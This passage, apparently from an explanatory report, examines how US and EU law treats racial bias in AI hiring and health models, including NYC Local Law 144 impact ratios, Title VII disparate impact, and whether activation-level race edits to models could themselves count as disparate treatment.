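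The effect on hiring is limited because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. Title VI offers less protection. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, only agencies have been able to enforce its disparate impact rules, so once an agency drops its rule, nobody can enforce it.

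The retreat could leave a gap in enforcement against biased AI. Federal agencies still act against intentional discrimination, but if an employer's model rejects an applicant because of a Black-sounding name, the employer may not know, and it is unclear whose intention would count. Testing remains lawful, and Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that in July 2025 the Attorney General recommended that organisations with federal funding evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

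### State and city laws

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring an audit for racial bias. Before an employer uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city, an independent auditor must have tested it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. For each racial group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

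If the tool selects 24% of White applicants and 18% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The law sets no minimum for this ratio.

This calculation can miss a gap that a paired test would show. Suppose a model selects 30% of both groups, so the ratio is 1, but would have selected only 20% of the Black applicants if they had had White names. A paired test on their applications would show a gap of 10 percentage points. Conversely, a model that ignores race can have a low ratio if the groups differ in experience or other qualifications.

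Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, but that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Mills also reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This applies even if only the vendor could have fixed the software.

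The next table compares what these laws and policies demand.

| Law or policy | Who has the duty | Tests of outputs | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly the provider | Required from December 2027 or August 2028, with no set measure of racial bias | Technical access by agreement, not specifically to weights or activations |
| Title VII, as applied in *Mobley* so far | The employer and possibly the vendor | Not required, but results can be evidence | Not required |
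| Section 1557 rule | The hospital or other health organisation | No specific test | Not required |
| Federal policy on disparate impact | Federal agencies | Not required, and less reason to compare selection rates | Not required |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer | Required every year | Not required |
| Connecticut SB 5, ban on an AI defence | The employer | Not required | Not required |

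### Is a correction itself treatment by race?

An American employer that corrects a biased model might face a claim that the correction is discriminatory. Title VII forbids disparate treatment, or acting against someone because of their race. The Constitution also requires a public body, such as a state university, to have a very strong justification for classifying people by race.

Some legal scholars, including Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, have defended race-aware algorithms under the law on affirmative action. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) objects that this defense concedes too much by assuming that any correction involving race is discrimination that needs a special justification. Employers already record applicants' race and try to recruit from a wider pool, and courts have accepted such efforts. Kim also points out that developers make many choices when they build a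 model. Several models may perform equally well but rank individuals differently, so nobody is entitled to the ranking that an uncorrected model would produce.

Kim's argument is strongest for changes that developers make before anyone applies, such as collecting better data. Karvonen and Marks's edit is a harder case because it changes the model's activations while the model is evaluating each applicant.

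A challenger could argue that the edit measures a racial signal in each application and then adjusts the application by an amount that depends on that signal. Some people will lose an interview as a result. Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. In 2023, after Kim's article, the Court also struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Judges may now be more suspicious of any system that takes race into account.

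The employer could reply that the edit applies one rule to everyone by setting the race reading to the same neutral value, much as deleting names from résumés replaces different signals with the same blank. Courts in disparate-treatment cases often ask whether the person would have received the same decision if they had been of another race, and a paired test measures almost exactly that. If the edited model treats matched applicants identically, it is hard to argue that race caused any of its decisions. The ban on adjusting scores also fits poorly, because the edit stops the model from scoring identical applicants differently and does not give racial groups different scales.

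The employer's case seems stronger the closer the edit comes to producing equal treatment. Nguyen and Tan's race averaging sharply cut LLaMA's acceptance rate for Asian job applicants, who would have good grounds to complain. An eraser that equalises group averages can also give two patients with the same symptom different readings because of their race. The direction of the original bias should not matter, since Title VII protects every racial group. Karvonen and Marks's edit mostly removed an advantage for Black candidates, whereas the scholars mainly discuss corrections that help them.

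Corrections that aim for equal selection rates carry more legal risk. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Justice Department opinion that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, partly because it may pressure employers to consider race. The opinion does not bind the courts, but it indicates that the current administration is likely to oppose such corrections. An edit computed from paired texts and checked with new paired tests would be easier to defend, although no US court appears to have ruled on one.
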